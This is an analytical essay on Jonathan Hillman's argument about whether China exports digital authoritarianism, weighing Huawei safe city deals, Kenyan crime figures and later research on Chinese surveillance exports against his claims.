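# Jonathan Hillman on whether China exports digital authoritarianism

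## What does Hillman answer when asked whether China exports digital authoritarianism?

Jonathan E. Hillman is an American policy researcher who spent years tracking China's infrastructure and technology projects abroad. Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. By 2019, many people in Washington were warning that China exports it, mainly by selling surveillance equipment to other governments. Hillman developed his answer between 2019 and 2021. He argues that the sales are real and that some buyers will use the equipment for repression, but that "exporting authoritarianism" describes the situation poorly. The equipment's effect on a country depends heavily on who runs it there and under what laws, so nobody can tell from a sales contract what that effect will be.

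Hillman, a witness at the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's hearing on 17 November 2021, objects in his written statement to talk of China exporting digital authoritarianism. In its notice for the hearing, *Techno-Authoritarianism*, the commission stated as fact that the Chinese model of censorship and surveillance "continues to spread" to governments with poor human rights records. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* that the model is spreading partly because the Chinese Communist Party promotes it, and finds the export of Chinese-style internet norms and laws even more troubling than the export of hardware.

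But in the same statement, Hillman warned Congress that the networks Chinese companies build could give Beijing the power to spy and coerce.

### What China sells

Most of the argument is about safe city systems, which are packages of cameras, recognition software and command centres that companies sell to authorities for policing and public security. The software looks for wanted people by their faces, reads number plates, or picks out behaviour that somebody has defined as unusual, such as wandering near a restricted area. It then alerts the police, and the results can flow into a central database and command centre. Smart city systems are a wider class of networked city technology that also includes traffic, energy and public services. In CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, Hillman and his co-author Maesea McCalpin counted a deal with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company,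 as a safe city agreement if it used the "safe city" name or included at least one item from Huawei's public-security catalogue, which ranges from facial recognition and social media monitoring to detectors for noise and abandoned objects. They left out public Wi-Fi and energy projects unless a security product came with them. A single agreement in their count might cover a whole country, one neighbourhood or a private commercial development, so "export" can mean very different things.

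The Digital Silk Road is the technology side of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects and deals, which Beijing announced in 2013. It was first named in 2015, as the "Information Silk Road". The term is a loose label for networks, cameras, cables, data centres and satellites. In *Jonathan Hillman on the Digital Silk Road's Increasing Importance*, Hillman told the journalist James Chater (2021) that no set of criteria certifies a project as part of it. He said the projects have a common aim, which is for China to rely less on foreign technology and for the rest of the world to rely more on China's. His 2021 testimony covers four areas: wireless networks, smart cities (which include safe cities), the internet backbone and satellites.

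### How he came to the question

Hillman came to study surveillance through his work on ports and railways. He directed research and writing at the office of the US trade representative from 2014 to 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jonathan E. Hillman*. He then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and ran its Reconnecting Asia Project until 2022. By 2021 the project's database held more than 14,000 infrastructure projects across Eurasia. He told Chater that such projects had included digital equipment all along, and "I just wasn't paying enough attention to it." His example was Piraeus, the mostly Chinese-owned port in Greece, where visitors notice the ships and containers but Huawei had also rebuilt the port's network.

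Hillman gives his view on exported authoritarianism in four texts. The earliest is his brief with McCalpin, which David Shinn (2019) dates to November 2019 in *Huawei and African Safe Cities*. The brief covers 73 safe city agreements in 52 countries and puts "exporting authoritarianism" in quotation marks.

A few months later Hillman wrote testimony for a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the bilateral relationship. The hearing did not take place as planned on 13 March 2020 because access to the Capitol was limited, so the commission's page for *A "China Model?"* (2020) presents the testimony in writing. Hillman's testimony, *A 'China Model?'* (2020), is mostly about development banks, UN agencies and Belt and Road deals, but it also shows how he thinks about Chinese initiatives. He argues that overreacting to one can make it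 look more important than it is. He recalls that when China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, commentators announced the end of American financial leadership. Five years later, two-thirds of the bank's senior staff had worked at existing development banks, and roughly half its projects had co-financing from those banks.

Hillman's book *The Digital Silk Road* came out on 19 October 2021, according to its Kirkus review. He testified to the Congressional-Executive Commission four weeks later.

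### Three claims inside one phrase

People who say that China exports authoritarianism can mean at least three things:

- Chinese companies sell tools that a government can use for repression.
- China sells or teaches methods of rule along with the tools.
- The sales leave the buyers' countries less free than they would otherwise be.

A country can easily import a camera network without any doctrine. It can also import a doctrine that changes nothing, because its government was already repressive or because its courts will not let the government act on what it has learned.

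Hillman accepts that China sells tools of repression. "Technology is a tool," he told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, in October 2021, adding that it can also help authoritarians. He told Congress that Chinese firms have been willing to sell "to essentially anyone". But he attributes much of the intention to the buyers. In an edited excerpt from the book, which a news site reposted as HotAir's *China's American surveillance state* (2021), he describes foreign leaders who know what Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, has supplied for China's crackdown on the Uyghurs, and who are intrigued rather than appalled. Those who lean authoritarian see a chance to monitor their domestic challengers. He writes that mayors in developing countries care as much about jobs and city services as mayors elsewhere do, but have less money.

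### "Neither inherently good nor bad"

Hillman declines to say in general whether the sales make countries less free, and he explains why in his 2021 testimony, *Techno-Authoritarianism*. He opens with a list of past American mistakes, and the top one is that US leaders "overhyped the benefits of connectivity". After the Cold War, American commentators predicted that the Communist Party would bring about its own downfall by letting in satellite television and the internet. The Party's leaders instead set out to modify these systems and use them for their own purposes. In response to commentators who now warn that China is exporting authoritarianism, Hillman says that telecommunications systems are tools, "neither inherently good nor bad", and that anyone who wants to understand their effects has to look closely at local contexts.

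The argument rests on a fair analogy. In the 1990s, people inferred from the equipment a country was installing that it would become freer. Somebody who infers repression from a Huawei contract today is reasoning the same way but reaching the opposite conclusion. The early part of the book discusses the 1990s error at length. Walter Hudson, who reviewed the book for the journal *PRISM*, sums up the lesson in his own words, writing that technology is "politically neutral".

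But the analogy proves less than it seems to. The forecasts of the 1990s failed because a determined government used the equipment for its own ends, which is an excellent reason to ask who is buying. The analogy isn't reassuring when the buyer is an autocrat, and most of the agreements that Hillman and McCalpin found were in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year, had classified as partly free or not free.

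The word "telecommunications" is also somewhat loose, because it covers technologies with different purposes. A phone network carries whatever people say over it, while a police command centre with facial recognition exists to watch people. The phrase "neither inherently good nor bad" fits a command centre less well than a subsea cable, even though a city can run a command centre well or badly and several Western countries have tried Huawei's products or bought similar ones from its competitors.

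Hillman and McCalpin write in the CSIS brief that Huawei's partners "are not blank canvases". Their laws, their institutions and the relative power of competing interest groups shape how they use the technology. Hillman and McCalpin call for case studies because most news coverage in 2019 was anecdotal. Hillman does not deny that Chinese systems make countries less free, but his position is that nobody had shown this in general and that the answer probably differs from place to place.

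### The harder lines in the book

Hillman's texts are in tension over whether China also exports methods of rule. Ethan Haylock, in a review of *The Digital Silk Road* for the Royal Air Force's journal, quotes page 128, where Hillman writes that Hikvision and Huawei "sell capabilities as well as methods". That is the last page of the chapter on surveillance, according to the contents list in CommBox's *The Digital Silk Road*, so Hillman probably ends the chapter on or near this point. Haylock takes the line as a sign that Chinese companies could help to set up an increasingly authoritarian digital order. Areesha Anwer (2023), in *Review – The Digital Silk Road*, paraphrases page 206 as an observation that digital authoritarianism is on the march. Anwer also quotes page 208, where Hillman writes that China's rise has "completely reversed a causal arrow" that guided American foreign policy.

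The arrow probably describes a change in what American policymakers think they should be doing, not how cameras affect a country. Sadia Basharat Wasti (2023), in a review also titled *The Digital Silk Road*, paraphrases what seems to be the same passage as saying that people expected technology to promote democracy, that the opposite happened, and that the assumption now is that democracies promote technology. In Wasti's paraphrase, both American parties want democracies to band together and compete with China. If the arrow instead used to run from technology to freedom and now runs from technology to repression, then Hillman made in October the error he warned Congress about in November. Wasti's paraphrase is loose, so the first reading is only probable.

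Hillman's clearest illustration of "methods" is a Hikvision training course he took, which taught installers to see more and never told them to check local regulations. In his 2020 testimony, he adds technical standards. He cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that, over three years, Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance standards to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Countries adopt such standards voluntarily, but developing countries often look to the agency for guidance. He also notes in the testimony that China promotes "cyber-sovereignty", a principle he says justifies censorship and the forced storage of data inside a country's borders, and that a growing number of countries are interested in it.

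This partly agrees with CNAS's claim about norms and laws, but Hillman stops well short of saying that China is teaching other governments to rule as the Communist Party does. In the same 2020 testimony, he writes that the world "is not clamoring for Chinese leadership". In a sentence from the book that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he uses different words for the Party's aims at home, where it wants to cement its "control", and abroad, where it wants to expand its "influence". China could gain influence over a foreign government without making that government any more or less free.

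The book and the testimony can mostly be reconciled. The line about methods concerns what the companies supply, while the line about tools concerns what happens after delivery, when a buyer may follow the seller's habits, adapt them or ignore them. Hillman had not changed his mind, since he tells the commission that his testimony draws on the book. The different audiences probably also explain some of the difference in tone. In November he was addressing a commission that had already announced that the Chinese model was spreading, so it was useful to tell the commission to look more closely.

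Hillman's answer leaves some tension, because the equipment is not quite a neutral tool if it comes with habits of use that include no safeguards. It would make use without safeguards more likely, and this effect should matter most where courts and regulators are weak, the places people worry about. Hillman acknowledges in his testimony that companies "press forward without safeguards", but he treats this mainly as a risk to their own reputations. He does not estimate how strong the effect is.

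### How old the position is

All of this dates from 2019 to 2021. Hillman then served on the secretary of state's policy planning staff from 2022 to 2023, where he led on economics and co-led on technology, and advised the secretary of commerce from 2023 to 2024. He is now senior fellow for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he directs a task force on economic security.

Hillman's focus has changed with his job. The articles, interviews and events that the Council on Foreign Relations lists for him between September 2025 and November 2026 are mostly about the US government taking stakes in companies, along with strategic stockpiles, private capital and economic security. A task force report on economic security and emerging technologies came out in November 2025. The title closest to his old topic is a February 2026 article in *Barron's* about Chinese firms that the Pentagon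 is watching, with a headline aimed at investors. No title on the list mentions surveillance exports. His statements on safe cities are now five to seven years old, and the list shows no later piece in which he set out to defend or revise them.

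## Who buys Chinese surveillance systems, and how far do buyers decide their use?

In 2019, Huawei's safe city agreements were mostly in middle-income countries that Freedom House did not rate as free, though nearly three in ten were in free countries. Later research supports Hillman's view that a country's own institutions shape what happens after the sale. But researchers have found that China's surveillance AI exports lean towards autocracies, and that Huawei's equipment tends to make autocracies more repressive online. Both findings make it harder to call the equipment a neutral tool.

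### Counting the agreements

For the CSIS brief, Hillman and McCalpin searched public sources in English and Chinese. They used Huawei's websites and promotional videos, the pages of government agencies and companies with smart city projects, news articles up to September 2019, and research by the Carnegie Endowment and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They found 73 agreements in 52 countries, counting memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and deals with private companies as well as with governments. Some of the agreements may never have got beyond a memorandum, so the total is not a count of working camera networks.

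They sorted countries by their average Freedom House rating from 2009 to 2018. Partly free countries had 44% of the agreements (about 32) and countries that were not free had 27% (about 20), for a combined 71%. Free countries had about 21 agreements. Asia had 37% of the agreements and sub-Saharan Africa 22%. Lower-middle-income countries had 42% and upper-middle-income countries 29%.

Hillman and McCalpin write that income "appears to be as strong of a predictor" of adoption as a country's freedom rating. The matching 71% figures can't establish this, because the brief has no figures on countries that didn't buy. If 71% of all countries were middle-income, a country's income group would not help predict whether it had signed with Huawei.

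*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, classes 63.3% of the countries in its data, and 52 of the 100 largest economies, as autocracies or weak democracies. If those shares roughly match the share of countries that are less free, a less free country had on average between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many Huawei agreements as a free one. The comparison is loose because the paper uses Polity scores rather than Freedom House's ratings.

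The brief gives no comparable baseline for income, such as the share of all countries that are middle-income. If that share were half, middle-income countries would have had about 2.4 times as many agreements on average as other countries, but if it were 60%, the ratio would be only 1.6. Income and freedom also overlap, because autocracies tend to be poorer than established democracies. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to analyse both together and include the countries that bought nothing.

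The count is also far from complete. The political scientists Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, cite an estimate by Chin and Lin that Huawei had installed safe city systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries by 2019. They cite another source for 2018, which gives 230 cities in at least 90 countries. The two sources probably counted differently, since the number of cities is unlikely to have tripled in a year. Both totals are still well above 52 countries. Secrecy is part of the reason the count is incomplete. Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions. Nobody knows whether the missing agreements resemble the ones that Hillman and McCalpin found.

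Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) counts only "platforms" for policing and public security, so she excludes a city that has bought Hikvision cameras but no platform. Hillman and McCalpin would include a Huawei deal for cameras alone.

### What buyers want

Hillman explains demand largely through the sales pitch. In the book excerpt that HotAir reposted, he writes that foreign leaders see a chance to get tools that could "reduce crime and spur growth". In his 2021 testimony to Congress, he says companies promise smoother traffic and even help against Covid-19, with cameras that detect people with fevers. They charge "cut-rate prices", and when an offer includes a loan, the system can appear to pay for itself. "In much of the world," he said, "cost trumps security." He presents some leaders' desire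 to watch their rivals as one motive among several.

Buyers' motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A president who wants fewer robberies may also want to know who attended an opposition rally, and the same command centre can help with both. A mayor may order cameras for traffic, and the interior ministry may later take an interest in them.

Buyers also choose under pressure. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) traces purchases to African governments' own demands as well as to China's diplomacy and the reach of its companies. Governments buy what is available and affordable, hoping to fill gaps in infrastructure and deal with local threats. DFRLab warns that writers who praise African agency without mentioning the obstacles to it "only romanticize African volition". Tight budgets also limit the choices of the mayors Hillman describes.

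Buyers have suppliers outside China. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, list the United States, Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries as active in AI and digital surveillance, and note that American companies provide much of the underlying hardware. Beraja and colleagues found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them, or about 15%, and American companies made 215. In smart city deals alone, China had 158 and Germany 124. Hillman argues that China's advantage is breadth, since only China has companies competing at every step, from making cameras to training AI and running the analysis.

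### Kenya's crime figures

Hillman and McCalpin checked one of Huawei's promises against public records. Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom installed a safe city system in Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes 1,800 high-definition cameras across Nairobi and a national command centre that supports 195 police stations. Huawei later announced that crime had fallen by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the areas the project covered, citing the Kenyan police's annual report.

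Police figures show a smaller fall in crime than Huawei's 46%. The National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* (2024) shows that reported crimes in Nairobi fell by 40%, from 7,288 in 2014 to 4,383 in 2015. Mombasa had 3,194 in 2015, up 8% from the 2014 police figure of 2,946 reported in The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*. Across the two cities, reported crimes fell by about 26%, or about 22% using the newspaper's lower 2014 figure for Nairobi, 6,732. Huawei's figure could still be true of particular districts, but the police report has no breakdown by district to check it against.

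Nairobi's 40% fall is still large, and the cameras may have contributed to it, but there are good reasons to doubt that they did. Mombasa got the same system and its crime count went up. Nairobi's count had already dropped by 18% in 2014. The police list patrols, community policing and faster prosecutions among their measures against crime, and mention CCTV only as something to modernise.

The later figures, from the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2016* (2024) and the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2018* (2024), are stranger still:

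| Year | Reported crimes in Nairobi | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,929 | |
| 2014 | 7,288 | −18% |
| 2015 | 4,383 | −40% |
| 2016 | 4,954 | +13% |
| 2017 | 7,434 | +50% |
| 2018 | 7,128 | −4% |

Recorded crime in Nairobi rose by half in 2017, while the national total rose by 1%. In 2015, when Nairobi's count fell sharply, the count for Kenya's Eastern region rose by 72%. Crime itself probably doesn't change so abruptly, and changes in how the police recorded it may explain much of the variation.

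Hillman and McCalpin write in their brief that reported crime in Nairobi rose in 2017 to above its level before installation. That is correct if the baseline is 2014, the year Huawei installed the system, but police recorded about 1,500 more crimes in 2013, the last full year without it, than in 2017. Hillman repeated the point to Congress in 2021, listing Kenya among the places where crime had risen. He and McCalpin were right that Huawei had not backed up its number, but they did not show that the system had failed. The Standard's *Revealed* (2026) reports 9,958 crimes in Nairobi in 2025, more than in any year in the table, but that figure doesn't account for the city's growth, so it can't establish whether the system has failed.

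Kenya also offers evidence about who decides how a system is used. Francois (2020), in *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya*, quotes Huawei executive Adam Lane, who says the company installs and maintains the technology and the police are "responsible for operating it". This is close to Hillman's own argument about buyers, though it also suits Huawei as the seller. In January 2019, officers used the system to direct the response to an attack on a Nairobi hotel and to trace the attackers' vehicle. Three years earlier, a Kenyan newspaper had reported that a private auctioneer worked with a senior traffic officer at the command centre to find loan defaulters and seize their property. Kenyans chose both uses, and neither appears to follow a model of government imported from China.

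### Which governments import from China

In the 2025 version of their paper, Beraja and colleagues examine the question that Hillman and McCalpin's percentages left open. They began with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report, searched for further deals by every surveillance AI company in a large financial database, and had people check the entries. Most of their analysis covers the 100 countries with the largest economies, including those that bought nothing. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had sold surveillance AI to the other, and did the same for 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as those related to robotics and genomics. The comparison with other goods matters because China might sell more of everything to autocracies.

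Economists found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy, relative to the pattern in its other advanced exports. American exports had no measurable tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies. Chinese aid did not explain the result. The economists repeated the test with 167 other characteristics of the importing countries, one at a time, and few were as strongly associated with buying from China as the political system was.

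This counts against Hillman and McCalpin's suggestion that income predicts adoption about as well as freedom, but does not quite refute it. The economists split countries at the median of each characteristic, so they could miss a pattern in which middle-income countries buy the most and both rich and poor countries buy less. The brief also covers only Huawei, while the economists cover every Chinese exporter they could find.

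The raw averages are less striking than the 22 points. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each, against 1.6 for established democracies. Across suppliers from all countries, established democracies averaged 18.2 deals, against 8.5 for the other group. Free and unfree countries both buy surveillance AI, but they tend to buy it from different countries.

The timing of purchases is better evidence of motives. Beraja and colleagues found that when political unrest in autocracies and weak democracies increased by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant. But they found no such pattern in established democracies, in China's other advanced exports, or in American sales of surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons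 did follow a similar pattern. Demand for city services such as traffic management doesn't easily explain the timing, because protests against a government wouldn't usually increase that demand.

The unrest result supports Hillman's argument that demand comes from the buyers and follows events in their own countries. But among less free governments, the wish for control seems to matter more than his emphasis on crime, growth and price suggests.

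The economists also found that the quality of elections declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They suggest that both the imports and the decline may result from a government's drive for more control, and don't claim that the imports caused the decline. When autocracies and weak democracies imported surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, the quality of their elections declined by a similar amount, though this estimate is less precise. That similarity is a good reason for caution about blaming the Chinese imports, since a government seeking more control can apparently use equipment from either country.

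### What happens after delivery

In a 2025 article in *Perspectives on Politics*, Carter and Carter studied the effects directly. They used a record of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They first asked which countries received the projects. Populous countries, poorer countries and those already receiving Chinese aid got more. A country's political system made no difference once they had accounted for other factors.

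This result and that of Beraja and colleagues seem to conflict because the two teams counted different things. About 90% of the Huawei money went to communications projects, many of them for ordinary telecoms equipment, whereas Beraja's team looked at facial recognition and similar AI. Hillman's argument about price probably fits phone networks better than surveillance systems.

Carter and Carter estimated the effects of Huawei projects using generalised synthetic control. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to predict how repressive the country would have been without the project. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened. They did this for expert ratings of four kinds of digital repression in each country: internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring, and arrests for online posts.

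In autocracies, filtering, shutdowns, monitoring and arrests all rose after projects worth at least $1 million. Carter and Carter estimated that the first three rose by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests by about 10%. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, and signs that the rule of law, free media and an active civil society protect democracies against this kind of misuse.

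This strongly supports Hillman and McCalpin's remark that Huawei's partners "are not blank canvases", because the same company's equipment had different results under different institutions. The article gives the example of Costa Rica, a large recipient of Huawei projects, where prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 over a unit that had been compiling citizens' confidential data. The president shut the unit down. In Uganda, the government ignored the laws that restricted it and later passed more permissive ones.

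But the result for autocracies counts against Hillman's view of the equipment as a neutral tool. Carter and Carter found that the spread of internet access, broadband and telephone lines did not have the same effect, so something about the Huawei projects, or about the governments that wanted them at that moment, went with more repression. If the effect in autocracies is this regular, knowing that the buyer government is an autocracy is enough for a reasonable guess, without waiting for a case study of the local context.

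The evidence for "no effect" in democracies is weaker than the article's abstract implies. When Carter and Carter included projects as small as $250,000, internet filtering in democracies rose by about half as much as in autocracies. Their estimates for social media monitoring in democracies were also positive, but inconclusive. All four of their measures concern the internet rather than police cameras in the street, so the article is only indirect evidence about safe city systems.

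Buyers don't always run the equipment alone. Carter and Carter cite press reports that Huawei engineers in Uganda shared an office with the police and helped them intercept the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, and track his location. They describe similar help against local journalists in Zambia, which had an elected government. The police in both countries picked the targets, but if the reports are accurate, Huawei's staff did part of the spying, a much larger role than the one Lane described in Kenya.

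## Does he think profit or state strategy drives the sales?

Hillman thinks both drive the sales, and he doesn't say which matters more. In his account, Chinese companies sell networks and surveillance systems to make money, and the Chinese government helps them because the same sales give it power abroad. He says twice in his 2021 testimony that China is positioning itself "to reap commercial and strategic rewards". Later research mostly supports this explanation. But he says little about China's training of foreign officials, which is the best evidence that Beijing also wants to spread its methods of rule.

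His clearest example of sales serving both profit and state strategy is BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Phones, cars and farm machinery made in China increasingly rely on it, and the country's satellite navigation industry took in $64 billion in 2019. The same satellites guide Chinese missiles and warships. Surveillance cameras are a similar case. In the book excerpt that HotAir reposted, Hillman quotes the chair of CETC, the state-owned defence electronics group behind Hikvision. The chair said in 2017 that it aimed to lead the development of China's electronics industry and to "build the cornerstone of national security".

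The balance between the motives still matters because they lead to different behaviour. If a customer can't pay, a company that only wants profit will drop them, but a government that wants influence may keep the project going with its own money.

### What Beijing wants from the sales

Hillman (2023) writes in *Chinas digitale Seidenstrasse*, the German edition of his book, that the Digital Silk Road combines two goals, technological independence at home and dominance of future markets abroad. It serves "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan to win commanding market shares in high-tech industries. He also writes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants the country to lead the world in setting standards by 2035.

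Hillman is more careful about intelligence and coercion. He told Congress that China "stands to gain" such powers if it achieves its ambitions for global networks. It could learn about company mergers still under discussion, or cut an adversary's communications in a crisis. But he does not show that Beijing helps companies sell the networks in order to gain these powers.

Hillman calls the contest with China first of all an economic and technological one, and he does not treat converting other countries to China's form of government as a central Chinese goal. He does write in the book that democracy is in retreat and digital authoritarianism is advancing. Hudson, in the *PRISM* review, reads the book as describing a "global and hegemonic" goal, with China as the gatekeeper of the digital world. Even that goal doesn't require other countries to copy the Communist Party, since a democracy can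 also depend on a Chinese network.

### From subsidies to lock-in

Hillman begins his explanation of how China gains this position with its domestic market. In the 1980s and 1990s, Chinese officials offered foreign telecoms companies access to a huge market in return for technology. The companies undercut one another to get in, and their local partners became their competitors. Once the Chinese companies had caught up, officials restricted the foreigners' access. Hillman accepts that there was plenty of theft, but he is more shocked by how much China obtained legally. When state security services held a trade fair in Beijing in 2000, about 300 foreign suppliers, many of them American, came to sell. Western companies, too, were evidently willing to sell to China's police for profit.

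State money then helps the Chinese companies expand abroad. Hillman told Congress that subsidies lower the cost of Chinese equipment worldwide, even if much of the spending is wasteful. State lenders also help buyers, so a developing country can get its own communications satellite for about $250 million and pay only a fraction of that up front. Sometimes Beijing pays for the equipment. Hillman told Chater that Huawei sells data centres the size of a shipping container, and that the Chinese government had paid for one in Serbia with grant money. He said he would turn down such a gift but could see why others wouldn't.

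Chinese companies used their low costs to sell in poorer and rural markets, which American companies had neglected for larger, richer ones. In 2021, Hillman said that Chinese suppliers had often won these markets by pricing wireless network equipment 20 to 30% below their competitors, and he put Huawei's share of Africa's 4G networks at roughly 70%. He gives no such price figure for safe city systems, though he says that they are cheap.

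For cameras, he gives figures on scale instead. According to the 2021 excerpt, Hikvision could make 260,000 cameras a day and had produced nearly a quarter of the world's surveillance cameras in 2019. That capacity works out to about 95 million cameras a year, though actual output may be well below it. Setiwaldi (2023), in *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, puts production at "tens of millions" a year and describes the company as founded and controlled by the state.

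A factory of that size would probably have low costs even without subsidies, and Hillman doesn't separate the two effects. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (Weber, 2024), a report for the International Republican Institute, an American group that promotes democracy, quotes a more commercial view from the campaign group Privacy International. Privacy International says Chinese surveillance companies get no direct state support for the vast majority of their foreign deals, and dominate the camera market largely because their products are cheaper and about as good. Hillman could still be right, because a subsidy paid to a factory in China wouldn't appear in a contract in Kenya, but it remains unclear how much of the low price comes from Chinese state subsidies.

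A buyer is locked in when it cannot afford to replace a supplier's equipment after installation. Operators often build 5G networks on top of their existing 4G ones, so a poor country that changes supplier may have to start again. Moving data from one cloud company to another is also expensive, and Hillman warns that a government trying to leave a Chinese provider might face economic pressure from Beijing. Only that pressure is specific to China, since any supplier benefits from lock-in. Hillman notes that some network operators prefer a single supplier even when it costs more.

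In the final step, equipment leads to influence. Chinese companies that carry and store other countries' data can also analyse it, and their technical standards spread along with their products. In his 2020 testimony, Hillman adds that China negotiates most Belt and Road deals with one country at a time. China is usually the stronger side, and it favours its own companies, standards and ways of settling disputes. A Chinese standard can therefore spread by contract, without approval from any international body.

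### How much of this is a plan?

Some of Hillman's evidence, such as the companies' willingness to sell to almost anyone, suggests a commercial motive. According to Setiwaldi, the United States and Britain were among the countries with the most Hikvision camera networks in 2021, with more than 600,000 and 250,000 respectively. A campaign to spread authoritarian rule would be unlikely to concentrate on those two countries. Cameras there might be useful for spying, but profit could also explain the sales.

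The Digital Silk Road has no criteria for membership, so it is also too loose to be a plan in the ordinary sense. Hillman writes in the book that the label became a handy marketing tool when Chinese technology companies came under closer scrutiny abroad. The wider Belt and Road Initiative grew in a similar way. Baark (2024) notes in *China's Digital Silk Road* that some projects began before the initiative's launch and were only later counted as part of it.

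A reviewer for the German outlet Table.Media complains that Hillman's picture of the Digital Silk Road and its implications "often remains vague" after about 350 pages (*Book Review*, 2021). Chatham House's magazine introduced El Kadi's *Are we caught in China's web?* (2021) as a critique of "an alarmist account".

Hillman had partly answered the charge of vagueness two months earlier, when he told Chater that the common thread was a shift in dependence, with China relying less on others and others relying more on China. That makes the subject clearer, but it doesn't show that there is a plan. Every successful export makes somebody more dependent on the exporter, so we would expect others to grow more dependent on China whether Beijing was directing the companies or they were simply selling well. China's falling reliance on others is better evidence of intent, because self-sufficiency is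 a declared policy. Hillman notes in the book that China's five-year plan of March 2021 made it a "strategic pillar".

In his 2020 testimony, Hillman says Chinese officials often judge projects as a portfolio rather than only by the return on each one. The secrecy of the deals also lets Beijing ask for political concessions and approve projects for non-economic reasons. If Beijing especially wanted to spread surveillance, its lending should therefore favour surveillance projects, which makes lending a more useful place to look for strategy.

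Weber's team studied a large dataset of Chinese state finance abroad, compiled at the College of William & Mary. They found grants, cheap loans and export credits for surveillance technology, but no sign that the state preferred to finance it over other exports. This is good evidence against a special programme for exporting surveillance, though it can't rule out strategic motives in particular deals. The finding fits a government that wants its companies to sell more of everything, which is close to Hillman's view.

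Ecuador shows how hard it can be to separate profit from state strategy. In 2011, President Rafael Correa asked Chinese military attachés for help with crime and bypassed public bidding to buy ECU-911, a national camera system. Chinese state money paid for it in exchange for oil. In 2017, Ecuador's comptroller general alleged that Chinese state-owned companies, including one that built the system, had overcharged the government by $32 million. Beijing may have wanted a friendly government in Latin America, but if the allegation is right, the companies were also seeking profit.

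### Standards and new institutions

Commercial and political interests are hardest to separate in technical standards. In *China's International Technology Standards Strategy and the Digital Silk Road*, Baark (2021) explains the commercial interest. Western companies own much of the intellectual property behind international standards, so Chinese manufacturers have had to pay for licences. If a standard relies on a Chinese company's patents, that company can collect licence fees from others.

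In his 2020 testimony, Hillman describes both commercial and political interests at the International Telecommunication Union. He says that Chinese companies were behind all the recent surveillance proposals there, and that succeeding in setting standards could "further cement their position in emerging markets". He describes the Chinese government's own work at the agency as more political. It tried to remove references to "freedom of expression" from texts and promoted wording that would give governments more say over the internet and civil society less.

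A submission is only a proposal, however, and Weber's team found extensive Chinese efforts in the main standards bodies but no dominant presence. Hoffman (2021), in *Double-Edged Sword*, cites a business group's finding that the number of committee secretariats China held at the International Organization for Standardization rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020, but we can't tell from that increase how large China's share had become. The findings are compatible, because Chinese companies can be the only ones making proposals about surveillance without controlling the organisations as a whole.

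Hillman was much less worried about the new institutions Beijing had founded. "It would be a mistake to exaggerate their current scale and effectiveness," he wrote. One of his examples is Dagong, a Chinese credit rating agency that began to rate governments in 2010. It gave China a higher grade than the United States, and Hillman's colleague Scott Kennedy found that it systematically marked democracies down and authoritarian governments up. By 2018 it was rating almost 90 countries, but Hillman wrote that "no one took this stunt seriously". Surveillance standards probably worried him more because Chinese companies already led that market. Investors could ignore Dagong without consequence, but a city with thousands of Chinese cameras has a practical reason to accept the standards they use.

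### Elizabeth Economy on the "China model"

Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar then at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a different conclusion in her testimony for the same 2020 hearing. She argues in *Exporting the China Model* (Economy, 2020) that Beijing does export its political and economic system and is increasingly comfortable doing so. She quotes Xi telling the Party in 2017 that China's system offered "a new option" to other countries. Soon afterwards he said China would not export its model, and a year later he again recommended its experience to developing countries.

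Economy doesn't deny the profit motive. She writes that China wants to deflect criticism and bring international norms closer to its own, and that Chinese companies can sell the technology the model relies on. She disagrees with Hillman mainly about what else China supplies. She cites two- to three-week seminars in which China taught officials from countries such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia how to censor and monitor the internet. An academy in Guangxi had trained almost 1,000 officials from South-East Asia, with lessons on guiding public opinion online. Tanzania and Zimbabwe modelled cybersecurity laws on China's, and Vietnam released a similar law after its officials attended a Chinese seminar.

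The seminars are a serious problem for an account based mainly on equipment. A camera company can profit from teaching police to use its cameras, but it gains much less when a ministry learns to censor. Hillman largely leaves such training out of both testimonies. The laws are weaker evidence of China's influence, because Vietnam was already a one-party state with its own reasons to control the internet.

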